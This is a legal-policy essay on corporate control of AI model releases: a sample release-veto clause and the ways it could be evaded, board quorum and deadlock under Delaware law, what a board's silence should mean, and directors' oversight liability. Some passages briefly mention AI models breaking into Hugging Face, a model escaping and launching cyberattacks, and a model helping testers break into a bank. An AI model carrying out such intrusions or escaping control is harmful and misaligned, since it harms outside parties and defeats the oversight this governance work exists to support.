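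| Exceptions | The company needs no consent for (a) an urgent change that only repairs a fault or restricts use, if it tells the holder within a day; (b) a test by up to 50 named outsiders on its own servers; or (c) an update for the same group of users that testing shows to be no more dangerous than a version the holder has approved. |
| Refusal | The holder shall give written reasons that concern a risk of severe harm, and may ask only for changes to the model, its safeguards or the way the company releases it. |
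| Remedy | The holder may ask a court to stop or reverse an unapproved release without proving financial loss. |

The first exception adapts a rule in the British model that lets a company apply for an urgent injunction without consent when there is no time to get it. This exception would have allowed OpenAI to restore the previous version of GPT-4o as quickly as it did in April 2025.

The clause states the threshold directly and does not refer to the company's safety framework. A charter that simply adopted the framework's thresholds might fail under *Seavitt*, and the company could escape the veto by rewriting the framework. But a fixed computing threshold goes out of date as developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power. The charter could instead make the trigger depend on a finding by a named outside evaluator. Similarly, an optional term in NVCA's (2025) model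 investors' agreement requires the company to notify investors promptly if the US government reclassifies one of its products as a critical technology.

A release veto also needs a different remedy from an investor's consent right. A court can void a share issue made without the investor's consent, but it can't undo a download. Damages wouldn't help either, because the trust loses no money when a dangerous model is released. The clause therefore depends on a court order blocking the release before launch, especially if the weights will be published.

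### Testing the clause for evasion

A manager who wanted to launch without consent could try several routes.

| What the company does | Does the clause stop it? |
|---|---|
| Calls the launch a beta or a research preview | Yes, because the trigger is use by people outside the team |
| Lets a partner test the model on its own customers, as Microsoft did with GPT-4 in India | Yes, because the clause covers partners |
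| Sells the model to a new company, which launches it | Yes, because the sale hands over the weights |
| Trains a smaller model to imitate the covered one | Unclear, until the clause says whether imitation counts as "derived" |
| Runs 40 separate tests with 50 people each | No, because the limit applies to each test |
| Gives an approved model new tools, such as control of a computer | Only if the tests show greater danger |
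| Opens an approved model to the general public for the first time, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT | Yes, because the group of users has changed |

Two of these gaps are easy to close. The limit of 50 testers should apply to each model in total, and "derived" should include training on another model's answers. The gap for new tools is harder to close, because management runs the tests and interprets the results. The company could send the trust a monthly list of the releases it considers exempt, and the trust could require consent for any of them. This would also help with disputes over what counts as an update.

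NVCA's experience suggests caution about adding a general ban on evading the clause. NVCA left a similar term, called a "no impairment" clause, out of its model charter. It considered the term a vague catchall that gives disgruntled investors grounds to sue, and Delaware courts interpret it narrowly anyway. Listing the likely ways to evade the clause takes more work but gives a judge something definite to enforce.

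Individuals can also act outside the company. NVCA notes that some investors worry about managers issuing tokens personally, and it suggests having the managers sign a promise that matches the company's. An AI company could put a similar promise about releasing the weights in the contracts of everyone with access to them.

Like any right limited to releases, the clause would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. To do that, it would also have to cover certain internal tests, and the trust would then be supervising research.

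### Using the veto as a bargaining chip

A veto holder can charge for its approval. Suppose each week of delay costs a developer $50 million. A holder who loses nothing by waiting could demand almost $50 million to sign a week earlier, even if it thought the model was safe. It might ask for cheaper shares, a board seat or special access to the model.

The danger is greatest when the veto holder competes with the company. Google owns part of Anthropic and sells the rival Gemini models. If it had a release veto, it could hold up a new Claude model until Gemini caught up. As a stockholder, it would generally be free to consider its own interests, and if it cited safety as its reason, outsiders would find that hard to disprove.

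The sample clause addresses this by barring anyone with a financial interest from holding the veto and by limiting what the holder can ask for. It still allows some bargaining, because a trust that agrees to a launch in return for stronger safeguards or a smaller first group of users is doing its job. A demand that the company spend 10% of its computing power on safety research is harder to judge. It might reduce risk more than any change to the model, but it would turn a veto over releases into control over the budget. The clause forbids such demands, though a company that wanted its trust to have that influence could grant it separately.

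### Where the comparison breaks down

Investors use consent rights to protect their own money. They lose money if they block a good deal or approve a bad one, so they have a reason to avoid both mistakes. The trustees in the sample clause would lose no money from either mistake. They could block useful models out of excessive caution or approve dangerous ones out of laziness, and other people would suffer the consequences. Unlike investors, those people could not sue, sell their stake or negotiate better terms.

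Investors also have far fewer decisions to make than the trust would. A startup may raise money every year or two and sell itself once, and investors can mostly leave it alone in between. A large AI developer may change its models several times a month. If the trust received 40 proposals a year and spent five working days on each, the reviews would take about 200 working days, nearly a full-time job for every trustee who took part. The trust would need staff, or exceptions broad enough to let most releases through without review.

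Investors' rights usually end when a company lists on a stock exchange. Most of the special promises in NVCA's investors' agreement expire just before the offering, and preferred stock usually converts into common stock at the same time. This suits investors, who can then sell their shares if they dislike what the company does. A listing doesn't make the company's models safer for the public, so the Class S share in the sample clause would have to survive the listing.

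## What happens when the board is silent or cannot meet?

The sample clause above blocks a model's release until the trustees consent in writing, but it sets no deadline for their answer. If two trustees fell ill and the others could not agree, the company might wait for months. A different clause could treat silence as consent after a deadline, which would allow the release in the same situation. Anyone drafting a right over releases has to know what counts as a board decision and choose what happens if the board doesn't make one.

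### How directors reach a decision

Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a board can act at a meeting only if a quorum attends. By default, the quorum is a majority of the total number of directors, and a majority of those present decides. On a board of seven, four directors make a quorum, and three of those four can pass a resolution. Unless the charter forbids it, the bylaws can lower the quorum to a third of the directors, so three could meet and two could decide. The charter of a nonprofit without stock, such as OpenAI's parent, can set the board's quorum even lower.

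Empty seats count toward the total used to calculate a quorum. In a 2020 case, Laster held that the only remaining director of a company with three board seats could not validly give himself 25 million shares and a salary of $150,000. A quorum required two directors, and he could not avoid that requirement by signing a written consent alone.

The same rule could have affected Anthropic in October 2026, when one of its seven seats was vacant. Unless its bylaws set a different number, the quorum was still four, so the trust's three directors could not have met to stop a launch if the other three had stayed away. Under the Delaware Code, when one class of stock elects certain directors, those still in office can fill a vacancy among them by majority vote, unless the charter or bylaws provide otherwise. So the trust's three directors might have been able to choose a fourth themselves.

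Board meetings need little preparation. Directors can join by telephone or video as long as everyone can hear one another. The law firm DLA Piper notes that Delaware's corporate statute sets no notice period for board meetings, though bylaws often do. A director who received too little notice can waive the notice requirement, even after the meeting, and attending normally counts as a waiver.

Directors can also act without meeting, by signing a written consent or agreeing by email, but only if all of them agree. One director who is on a long flight, in hospital or opposed can block a written consent. An absent director blocks a meeting only if too few others attend to form a quorum. Suppose, for illustration, that a company has an 80% chance of reaching each of five committee members on a given weekend, independently of the others. It would reach all five 33% of the time, but at least three,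 a majority, 94% of the time.

A director who expects to be away can sign a consent in advance that takes effect when a stated event happens, up to 60 days later. The director can withdraw it before it takes effect. Before a holiday, for example, a committee member could consent to postponing a launch if the final cyberattack tests went badly. The other members would still have to sign. Unlike a stockholder, a director can't give a colleague a proxy.

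Committees have some extra ways to keep working when members are absent or seats are vacant. By default, a committee's quorum is a majority of the directors then serving on it, so vacancies don't count. The board can name alternates to replace absent members. The bylaws can also let the members who attend appoint another director to sit in for an absent one if they all agree, even when too few are there for a quorum. A committee can normally also delegate its powers to a subcommittee of as few as one member.

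A safety committee with two alternates and a subcommittee for weekends would seldom be unable to act. At OpenAI, however, the alternates would be less independent than some of the members they replaced. The only two Foundation directors who don't sit on the company's board, Kolter and Christiano, are already on the safety committee, so any alternate would also be a director of the company.

### Emergencies

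Delaware relaxes these rules in an emergency, such as an attack on the United States, a nuclear disaster or a pandemic. Under the Delaware Code, a board can adopt emergency bylaws that let any officer or director call a meeting and treat whichever directors attend as a quorum. The bylaws can also list people who will count as directors if too few directors attend.

Before 2020, emergency bylaws applied only if the board could not readily assemble a quorum. An amendment removed that condition, as Skadden's *Adoption of Emergency Bylaws Continues* (2021) explains. BCLP's *Emergency Bylaws Considerations in Light of the COVID-19 Pandemic and Beyond* reviewed company filings and found that about 22% of S&P 500 companies had emergency bylaws of some kind.

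If a company has no emergency bylaws, the statute requires it to notify only the directors it can feasibly reach. If too few directors attend, the officers present count as directors, in order of rank, until there is a quorum. This could be awkward for a safety decision, because executives could then vote on a release they had proposed. To prevent this, a board could adopt emergency bylaws with its own list of substitutes, such as former directors or outside experts.

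An ordinary launch would not count as an emergency, and neither would two directors being on holiday. It is less clear whether a large cyberattack by an escaped model would count, because the statute's examples are mostly wars and epidemics. Emergency bylaws can include any provision that is practical and necessary in the circumstances, so a company could use them to let any single director suspend a model during such an attack.

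### Deadlock

A board can also meet but fail to decide because the vote is tied. A charter can let one director break ties, as Anthropic's did for its chief executive. For safety matters, a company could instead give the tie-breaking vote to an independent chair.

If a deadlock persists, any stockholder can ask the Court of Chancery to appoint a custodian, an outsider with power to run the company's business. The court can do so only if the directors are too divided to produce the required vote, the stockholders cannot end the division, and the deadlock is causing or threatening irreparable injury to the business. The law firm Morris James describes *Kleinberg v. Aharon*, in which a board split three to three over issues including a business deal and the chief executive's future. A split like that meets the first condition, but a stockholder would still have to prove the other two.

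This remedy is far too slow for a launch. In the dispute over the translation company TransPerfect, the Court of Chancery issued its opinion in August 2015, after a six-day trial, and its order appointing a custodian to sell the company in July 2016, according to the Delaware Supreme Court. A stockholder can ask for a temporary custodian in the meantime, but the court may refuse. *Chancery Refuses to Appoint Temporary Custodian for Deadlocked Company* (2014) reports a case in which it did, although the company's two directors were deadlocked and so were its stockholders.

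The test also concerns harm to the company, not to the public. If a board deadlocked over a dangerous but profitable model and the model launched by default, the business might do very well, and a stockholder would struggle to show the injury the statute requires.

### What silence can mean

The simplest default is that silence means no, as in American drug approval since 1962. An overworked or nervous reviewer can then hold back a good product indefinitely without having to refuse it.

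Under deemed approval, a proposal counts as approved if the deciding body doesn't respond by a deadline. For example, under California's Permit Streamlining Act of 1977, many building projects are approved automatically if a public agency doesn't decide within a set time after the environmental review, provided the public had notice.

The US Constitution treats a president's silence on a bill as approval in some cases and refusal in others. If the president neither signs nor vetoes a bill within ten days, not counting Sundays, it becomes law. But if Congress has adjourned by then and the president cannot return the bill to it, the bill dies. A company could borrow this idea by treating a committee's silence as consent if enough members were available to meet, and as refusal if they were not.

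A third possibility is to stop the clock until the reviewer has the information it requested. In American merger review, when an agency requests more documents, the companies must wait until they have substantially complied and then, in most cases, for another 30 days. The agencies can still sue them after the merger. Companies can also withdraw their filing and resubmit it to give the agency more time, which they may prefer to a long demand for documents.

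An agency could abuse such a rule by always finding something missing. California limits this by giving the agency 30 days to decide whether an application is complete. If it misses that deadline, the application counts as complete.

Under the last two defaults, silence is not a final answer. One passes the decision to a smaller group, such as the chair and one other director. The other lets the company release the model temporarily, with permission that lapses unless the board confirms it, as in the British procedure for urgent rules.

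### The clause on Anthropic's registration statement

Anthropic gave up an automatic right to proceed when it prepared to sell shares to the public. A company must register its shares with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling them. Under section 8(a) of the Securities Act (official text on govinfo), a registration normally takes effect on the twentieth day after filing. The SEC explained in the Federal Register (2025) that this happens without any action by its staff. A company can give up this right by including a "delaying amendment" in its filing.

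The registration statement that Anthropic filed on October 26, 2026 had a clause on its cover postponing the effective date until the company filed a further amendment or the SEC chose a date. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) repeated the clause on November 2. Without it, the original filing would have taken effect after 20 days, on November 15, but the amendment would have restarted the count and moved the date to November 22. The SEC declared the registration effective on November 18, according to Anthropic (2026), so in this case waiting for a decision took four days less than relying on silence would have.

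Companies have a practical reason to give up the automatic date. In normal times, a company that relied on it had to file its final share price and then wait 20 days, during which the market could move.

The SEC suspended that requirement when a government shutdown closed most of its operations in October 2025. New guidance on October 9 let companies omit the price and still go ahead after 20 days, according to *SEC Allows Registration Statements to Take Effect During Government Shutdown* by Bell, Ben-Tzur and colleagues. Companies used the automatic route for about six times as many filings as in the 2018–19 shutdown. Winston & Strawn's *Back in Business* reports that companies that had removed the delaying amendment did not have to restore it when the SEC reopened.

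Some safeguards remained when filings took effect automatically. Manatt's *SEC Issues Interim Guidance as Shutdown Continues* notes that companies were still subject to the usual liability for false or missing information. Morrison Foerster's *What to Know About the Effect of the U.S. Government Shutdown* says the SEC could also issue a stop order in an emergency or ask a company to amend its filing afterward. An AI company that treats its board's silence as consent could likewise keep a right to reverse the release.

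Securities law also bars companies from presenting the SEC's inaction as approval. The cover of Anthropic's filing states that no regulator has "approved or disapproved of these securities" and that claiming otherwise is a crime. A release policy could include a milder version of this rule. If a model launched because the committee missed a deadline, the company would have to say so and could not tell customers that its directors had approved the model.

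### Do deadlines speed decisions or make them worse?

The best-known evidence comes from American drug review. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees, and in return the agency accepted target dates for its decisions. Approval times for ordinary new drugs roughly halved over the next decade. The fees also paid for many more reviewers, so the faster approvals were not due to the deadlines alone.

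Faster decisions may have been worse. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had more safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. For example, manufacturers were more likely to withdraw them for safety reasons. FDA staff disputed the data, but the finding is still a reason for caution because a hurried reviewer might miss faults.

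If the FDA misses a deadline of this kind, the drug is not automatically approved, and the company keeps waiting. Under deemed approval, a reviewer who runs out of time must either refuse the product or let it through unexamined, and some will refuse. The Clean Water Act gives American states up to a year to certify that projects such as dams will meet state water standards, or they lose their say. States that could not finish in time have sometimes refused certification "without prejudice", which lets the applicant try again.

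The parties can also agree to avoid a deadline. The owner of several dams on the Klamath River, in Oregon and California, withdrew and resubmitted its request every year for more than a decade, so the states' one-year deadline never passed. In 2019 a federal appeals court ruled that the states had lost their right to object because of this arrangement. A safety committee and a friendly chief executive could do the same with a 14-day limit. That might be sensible if both wanted more tests, but outsiders could no longer use the limit to judge how long a review could last.

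This evidence suggests that a deadline is more useful when the board has enough staff to meet it. A deadline may lead a part-time committee to make more hasty approvals or more defensive refusals, depending on which mistake its members fear more.

### What the AI companies have published

Under OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023 and since replaced, management's decision stood if the board did nothing. OpenAI also specified that the Safety Advisory Group could not "filibuster" by withholding its advice.

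The framework also had a fast track for emergencies. When a severe risk developed quickly, the staff who tested the models could ask the group to handle their report urgently, and the group's chair was supposed to coordinate an immediate response with leadership. The fast track gave the directors no special role. OpenAI also planned safety drills at least once a year to practice its default responses. A drill would be an easy way to test whether a committee of directors could meet on a weekend.

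Any rules for when the safety committee doesn't act, such as a quorum or a deadline for its final review, would most likely be in the 2024 written consent or the planned contract between the nonprofit and the company. Neither had been published as of September 2026, so outsiders can't tell whether a model would launch if the committee failed to meet.

Anthropic's current policy is clearer. In the marginal-risk cases that need a vote, the board and the trust must approve "explicitly", so their silence can't count as consent. An ordinary launch can go ahead if they say nothing. Any rules for when the trustees fail to act are probably in the trust agreement, which was not public in early October, according to loops.

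Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, read literally, bars the general release of a model at a critical capability level if the governance body that reviews its safety case says nothing. But the release doesn't depend on a vote by the directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

### A launch on Wednesday

Suppose a safety committee has five members, as OpenAI's probably does. At 5 p.m. on Friday, January 8, 2027, management sends them the papers for a launch on Wednesday, January 13. The report on whether the model can carry out cyberattacks will not be ready until Monday. One member is in hospital and another is at sea until Thursday. The other three can be reached by phone.

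If two of a board's five members are absent, the other three can still hold a valid meeting because they are a majority, and two votes will then decide. They can't act by written consent, because the two absent members would have to sign too. If one of the three votes yes, one votes no and one abstains, a motion to approve the launch fails, and a motion to stop it would fail on the same split.

If two of the three committee members vote to hold the model back, it doesn't launch on Wednesday under any of the five defaults. The defaults matter if the committee does not meet or cannot agree.

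| Default | What happens on Wednesday | What happens later |
|---|---|---|
| Silence means no | The model stays unreleased | It waits until the committee approves it |
| Silence means yes from noon on Tuesday | The model launches | It stays available unless someone can reverse the release |
| The committee has five days to object after the papers are complete | The model stays unreleased | The five days start on Monday, so it can launch on Saturday, January 16 |
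| The decision passes to the chair and one other director on Tuesday | It depends on those two | If they disagree, the company needs another default |
| The company may release the model for 14 days | The model launches | The company withdraws it on January 27 unless the committee has confirmed the release |

Stopping the clock works well here. It delays the company by three days, and the member at sea gets back in time to read the missing report and vote. The temporary release gives the committee even more time, as well as evidence of how people use the model. But the missing report is about cyberattacks, and an attacker could do a lot of damage in two weeks.

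Treating silence as approval works worst, because the committee would have less than a day to consider the most important report. It would do less harm if the launch were a minor update and all its tests were finished. A company could reasonably treat silence as approval for such updates and require a vote before it publishes a model's weights or releases a much more capable model.

### How each side can exploit silence

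If silence counts as approval, managers gain by making it hard for the committee to act. They can send the papers on a Friday evening, bury the worrying result in 800 pages, or pick a launch date when members are traveling. A single member who supports the launch may also be enough to stop the committee from acting. If only three members can be reached and the other two oppose the launch, the supporter can deny them a quorum by not joining the call.

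If silence means no, an opponent of the launch can block two supporters in the same way, by staying off the call. In both cases, the bylaw that lets the members who attend appoint another director for the meeting solves the problem. The two on the call would have to agree on a substitute, and the three of them could then vote.

Stopping the clock gives power to whoever decides that the papers are incomplete. Kelsey used repeated requests for more information to keep thalidomide off the American market, but a committee could also use them to block a model it disliked without giving a reason. If management could declare its own papers complete, it could cut the review short. An independent secretary could decide instead, using a list of required tests that both sides had accepted beforehand. Later questions would stop the clock only if they concerned new evidence.

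When a decision passes to two directors on duty, managers have a reason to wait for a weekend when that pair is sympathetic. Committee members may also be too willing to use this rule, since it lets them leave an unpopular decision to two colleagues. A company could reduce both problems by choosing the pair at random for each proposal and withholding their names until management has submitted the papers.

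The company could also abuse a temporary release by replacing the model with a slightly changed version on the thirteenth day and claiming another 14 days. The rule should count the days across all versions of a model. Even then, customers will have begun to rely on the model, and the committee will find it harder to let the permission lapse than to refuse it at the start.

The wording of a deadline can also decide a dispute. Under Delaware's general rule for electronic documents, a message can count as delivered when it reaches a system the recipient has designated, even if nobody knows it is there. The rule excludes formal notices, but a company's own policy might adopt something similar. The time allowed for a response would then start as soon as the email arrived, even for a board member in hospital. A fairer policy would start it when enough members for a quorum had confirmed receiving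 the papers, and would count only working days.

Any member should also be able to call a meeting, and the minutes should record who missed it and why. They would then show if a member was regularly unavailable before difficult votes. They would also help a director who had tried to act, because courts may later ask how the directors responded to a warning.

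## Can directors be liable for a release they approved or did not stop?

Stockholders can try to hold directors liable for a harmful release by challenging a decision the board made, such as a vote to approve the launch, or by accusing the directors of failing to oversee the company. Delaware law makes both claims hard to win. Oversight claims have done best against boards that hardly looked at their company's main danger, so staying out of release decisions does not make a board safe from liability.

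### When the board made a decision

Delaware courts review most board decisions under the business judgment rule. They presume that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed the decision was good for the company. Unless the plaintiff can rebut that presumption, the directors win, however badly the decision turned out. The rule would protect a board that studied a model's test results, questioned the staff and approved the launch, even if the model later caused a disaster. It would also protect a board that went through the same process but held the model back and lost a year's profits.

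In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors lost the protection because they had not informed themselves. Trans Union's board approved the sale of the company at a two-hour meeting called the day before. The directors relied on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, and had seen neither the merger agreement nor a study of the company's value. The price was well above the market price, but the Delaware Supreme Court held that they had been grossly negligent. A board that approved a powerful new model after one short phone call, without seeing the safety tests, would have a similar problem.

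The board would probably not have to pay, though. In 1986 the Delaware legislature responded to *Van Gorkom* by letting companies adopt a charter term that frees directors from paying damages for carelessness, even gross negligence. Most large companies have one. The term doesn't cover disloyalty, bad faith or a knowing violation of the law. Since 2022, charters have also been able to protect senior officers, but not against claims brought on the company's behalf. An executive who recklessly launched a model could therefore owe the company damages even if the directors who approved the launch did not.

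### When the board failed to watch

The oversight duty comes from the *Caremark* case of 1996. Caremark, a health care company, had paid about $250 million in penalties and reimbursements over payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Stockholders sued the directors for not preventing this. The Court of Chancery approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing, but it said directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for bringing them important information.

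The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the oversight duty in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), after the bank AmSouth paid $50 million for failing to report suspicious transactions. Directors breach it only if they knowingly fail to do their job, either by making no attempt to set up a reporting system or by setting one up and then ignoring it. The court treated this as disloyalty, so a company's charter can't excuse it. AmSouth's directors won because the bank had a reasonable reporting system, even though that system had failed.

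*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) applied the duty to a dangerous product. In 2015, a listeria outbreak at the ice cream maker Blue Bell killed three people. The company recalled all its products, stopped production at every plant and laid off more than a third of its workforce, according to Foley's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*. It also needed rescue financing that heavily diluted its stockholders, the legal news site Mondaq reports.

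Blue Bell's board had no committee on food safety, no schedule for discussing it and no rule requiring management to report on it. Managers had received worrying reports before the deaths, but the minutes contained no sign that the directors heard about these reports. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit go ahead, holding that a board may be acting in bad faith if it makes no effort to stay informed about a compliance issue "intrinsically critical to the company's business operation" (quoted in Jones Day, *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects*, 2019).

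### Boeing's board and the 737 MAX

Boeing's directors had approved a dangerous product, the 737 MAX, which was an older airplane with new, larger engines. *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021) sets out the stockholders' account, which the Court of Chancery had to accept at that stage of the case if it was specific enough. According to that account, the board approved development of the plane in August 2011, and three people at the meeting recalled that no director asked whether the change was safe. The board then gave the chief executive authority to settle the final design, build the plane and deliver it without coming back to the board.

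Engineers later added software that could push the plane's nose down in response to one faulty sensor. The directors had no later vote at which they could ask about it. An AI company's board could make the same mistake by approving a model when training starts and leaving the launch to management.

The first crash, in October 2018, killed 189 people. The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, first wrote to the board about it a week later and said the fleet was safe. The directors had an optional call with him in late November. In December they set aside five minutes for a legal memo that included the crash, and in February they decided to postpone any investigation of their own. A second crash killed 157 people on March 10, 2019. The board did not consider grounding the plane until after the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded it on March 13.

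The directors could have used their general authority to ground the plane at any point in those four and a half months, so they effectively had a right of reversal. They had no safety committee, no regular discussion of airplane safety and no channel for employees' complaints to reach them. The court held that the FAA's approval of the plane did not make up for this, and it allowed the claim against the directors to proceed.

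The parties settled for $237.5 million, paid to Boeing. The company also agreed to keep a board committee on aerospace safety, have at least three directors with relevant expertise, and separate the jobs of chair and chief executive (Zurn, 2026, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*).

Officers have an oversight duty too, as Vice Chancellor Laster held in 2023 in a case about sexual harassment at McDonald's. The duty covers an officer's own area of the business, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A head of security who knew that thieves could easily copy a model's weights would have to deal with the problem or report it upward. This could help a board that depends on managers for information, because an officer who deliberately hid a serious warning from directors could be personally liable.

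### Why most of these suits fail

An oversight claim belongs to the company, so its board normally decides whether to bring it. A stockholder who wants to sue without asking the board must show with specific facts that too many directors have conflicts of interest for the board to judge the matter fairly, usually because those directors would probably be liable themselves. The stockholder must do this before getting the wide access to documents and witnesses that comes later in a lawsuit. In a second Boeing case, the court limited stockholders to records they had obtained through a formal inspection request, according to Today's General Counsel's *Delaware Court Blocks Discovery to Support Demand Futility in Boeing Suit*.

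The 2021 Boeing ruling relied partly on emails between directors and Muilenburg. Delaware's 2025 limits on stockholders' inspection of company records have made such emails harder to get. Stockholders who want more than formal documents now generally have to show that the company lacks those documents, or prove a compelling need for a particular record.

Keeping poor minutes doesn't help directors much, however. In the 2021 Boeing case, the court said that if information helpful to the directors was missing from the company's documents, it could infer that the information did not exist (Weil, 2021). If directors seriously debated a model's safety but nobody wrote it down, a judge might assume they never discussed it.

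The plaintiff also has to show bad faith, which courts are much less willing to find when the danger was a business risk than when the company was breaking the law. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a suit over a massive cyberattack on the software company SolarWinds, even though it accepted that cybersecurity was critical to the company's business. According to Skadden (2022), the directors had not let the company break the law, had at least a minimal reporting system, and had not ignored sufficiently strong warnings. Morris James' *Court of Chancery Finds That Complaint Fails To Adequately Plead Caremark Claim* notes that claims that have survived a motion to dismiss have generally involved violations of law or regulation.

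Boeing's new board benefited from the same rules. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet because workers had not replaced four bolts. Stockholders sued again and filled 95 pages with warnings from the board's own reports, but the court dismissed the case in August 2026. The safety committee had met at least 23 times in about two and a half years, and the full board had discussed safety at every meeting. The judge, who had also decided the 2021 case, did not want to turn thorough reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty".

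In *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, Yim, Cohen and Weiden explained what counts as a red flag after the ruling, meaning a warning that directors can't ignore in good faith. The directors must have seen the warning, and it must clearly call for action and concern misconduct similar to what later caused the loss. They thought the ruling was harder on plaintiffs than other recent ones, though they noted that the accident had caused only minor injuries.

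Courts still allow some claims to proceed. In January 2026, the Court of Chancery let an oversight suit over sexual misconduct go forward against a company's directors and chief executive, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Ruling Could Encourage Toxic Culture Cleanup* (2026).

### What law could an AI release break?

Courts distinguish legal violations from business risks, so directors' liability depends largely on whether a dangerous release is also illegal. A release might violate copyright, privacy or export control law. Three states have also passed laws that apply to large developers and address severe risks from the most advanced models.

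| Law | In force from | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 1, 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit starting in 2028 |

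California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to Morrison Foerster, Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of these developers.

None of the three laws bans a release just because the model is dangerous. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have banned releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed that rule. The laws instead rely largely on the developer's own framework. If the framework required a board vote for a certain kind of model, releasing one without the vote would break California law.

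This could make AI safety a compliance matter that boards must monitor, as food safety was at Blue Bell. Directors would need to know whether the company was following its framework, most obviously through a regular report. SB 53 also requires the framework to cover the security of unreleased weights. If hackers stole a model because the company had ignored its own security rules, its directors would find it harder than SolarWinds' directors did to defend themselves on the ground that the company had broken no law.

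However, a vague framework is hard to violate. A company's lawyers may advise it to promise less, or to keep its strictest promises in a separate voluntary policy. A board's approval right would add more legal pressure if it appeared in the document the state can enforce.

Directors can't justify an illegal launch on the grounds that the fines are much smaller than the cost of postponing it. If a delay would cost $50 million a week and the fine were $1 million, a board that knowingly chose to launch illegally would be disloyal under Delaware law, even if the company made money. Stockholders would still need to show that the company suffered a loss, which might come more from lawsuits and lost customers than from the fine.

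According to Weinstein, Richter and Ranga, in *Caremark Claim Survives Board’s Delay in Ending Illegal Practices*, Regions Bank paid $191 million over illegal overdraft fees, and a stockholder sued to make the directors repay it personally. The Court of Chancery let the claim proceed in September 2025. Yim and colleagues explain that the court thought the board had put off ending the fees while it planned how to replace the revenue. Directors who kept an unlawful model online for several months until its successor was ready could face the same accusation.

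The Illinois audits may give boards warnings that are hard to dismiss. If an auditor told the directors that the company had broken its framework, they would know both the problem and the law involved. A general staff report that risks were rising would be much weaker evidence of that knowledge.

### The AI lawsuits so far

Stockholders have begun to sue directors over AI, but mostly over the data used to train models. In April 2026 a stockholder sued Adobe's directors and officers, alleging that they knew the company had trained AI tools on pirated books. The D&O Diary (2026), a blog about directors' liability and insurance, noted that such suits face formidable defenses, including the business judgment rule. Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement* describes a similar case against Apple's directors and executives.

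Phil Rosen, an Alphabet stockholder, sued 13 of its directors and officers on November 11, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Shareholder Sues Pichai, Page, Brin and Board Over AI Training* (2026) reports that the suit concerns copyrighted works and recordings of people's voices. In his complaint, Rosen accuses the board of ignoring red flags, according to Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*.

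These plaintiffs can point to specific laws and to existing lawsuits against the companies, which a stockholder worried about biological weapons or escaped agents may not be able to do. The cases are in federal courts and their claims are unproven. *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reports that no Delaware court had ruled on an oversight claim about AI risk as of mid-May 2026.

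### What each right adds to the evidence

A right over releases affects what the directors know, what they have to decide and what documents they leave behind.

| Right | What the company's records would contain | What would help the directors | What would help a plaintiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | A vote and the papers behind it | Questions and conditions in the minutes | Papers showing that the launch would be illegal |
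| Veto | Notice of the launch | A recorded decision not to object | A clear warning that nobody discussed |
| Delay | The reason for waiting | Proof that the company fixed the problem | A launch with the problem still there |
| Reversal | Reports of harm after launch | A prompt meeting and reasons for the outcome | Repeated reports of illegal harm, and no meeting |
| Notification | The notice | Follow-up questions to management | A specific warning and no response |

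An approval right leaves the fullest record, and stockholders can usually inspect the papers the directors used, which makes it easier to prove what the board knew. The D&O Diary reports that a Microsoft stockholder sued in June 2026, alleging that the company's directors had "received regular reports and approved the key decisions" on AI strategy. But the vote also lets directors invoke the business judgment rule. Directors who read a worrying report and approved a lawful launch for sensible reasons should normally not be held liable.

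Directors who hold a veto need to record a decision even when they choose not to use it. In *Aronson v. Lewis* (1984), the Delaware Supreme Court said that the business judgment rule can protect a conscious decision not to act, but has no role if directors failed to act without making one. Suppose two boards receive the same report and both let the model launch. One discusses the report for an hour and records why it didn't object, while the other never discusses it. If the model causes the same harm in both cases, the second board is in a worse legal position, though it would still win unless the plaintiff could show bad faith.

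A delay can make it harder for directors to defend themselves later, because it usually shows that they knew about a fault. If they postponed a launch until staff fixed a security hole, then released the model with the hole still open, they could hardly claim that nobody had warned them. If they learned in the meantime that the hole was harmless, the minutes should record that.

Directors who can reverse a release but don't face a greater risk of liability as evidence of harm accumulates. One complaint about a chatbot proves little, but fifty detailed complaints about the same illegal conduct would probably require the board to act, though not necessarily to withdraw the model. It could order limits on use or a quick repair. A board that considered these options and chose one would be in a far better legal position than Boeing's was in early 2019.

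A notice proves only that the directors received what it contained. They would be on notice of little if it read "Testing is complete, with some open issues," but of much more if it read "The model helped testers break into a bank in nine of ten attempts." A board also can't excuse itself by saying it had only a right to be notified, because directors can always use their general authority over management. Anthropic's trustees have a better excuse because they can't give management orders.

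### Would the Hugging Face attack have been a red flag?

The weeks before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face show how hard it can be to identify a red flag in time. Even if the safety committee had received reports of the suspicious activity and the server crash, a court might have found them too vague to count as a red flag, because a crashed server inside the company is not much like an illegal attack on someone else's.

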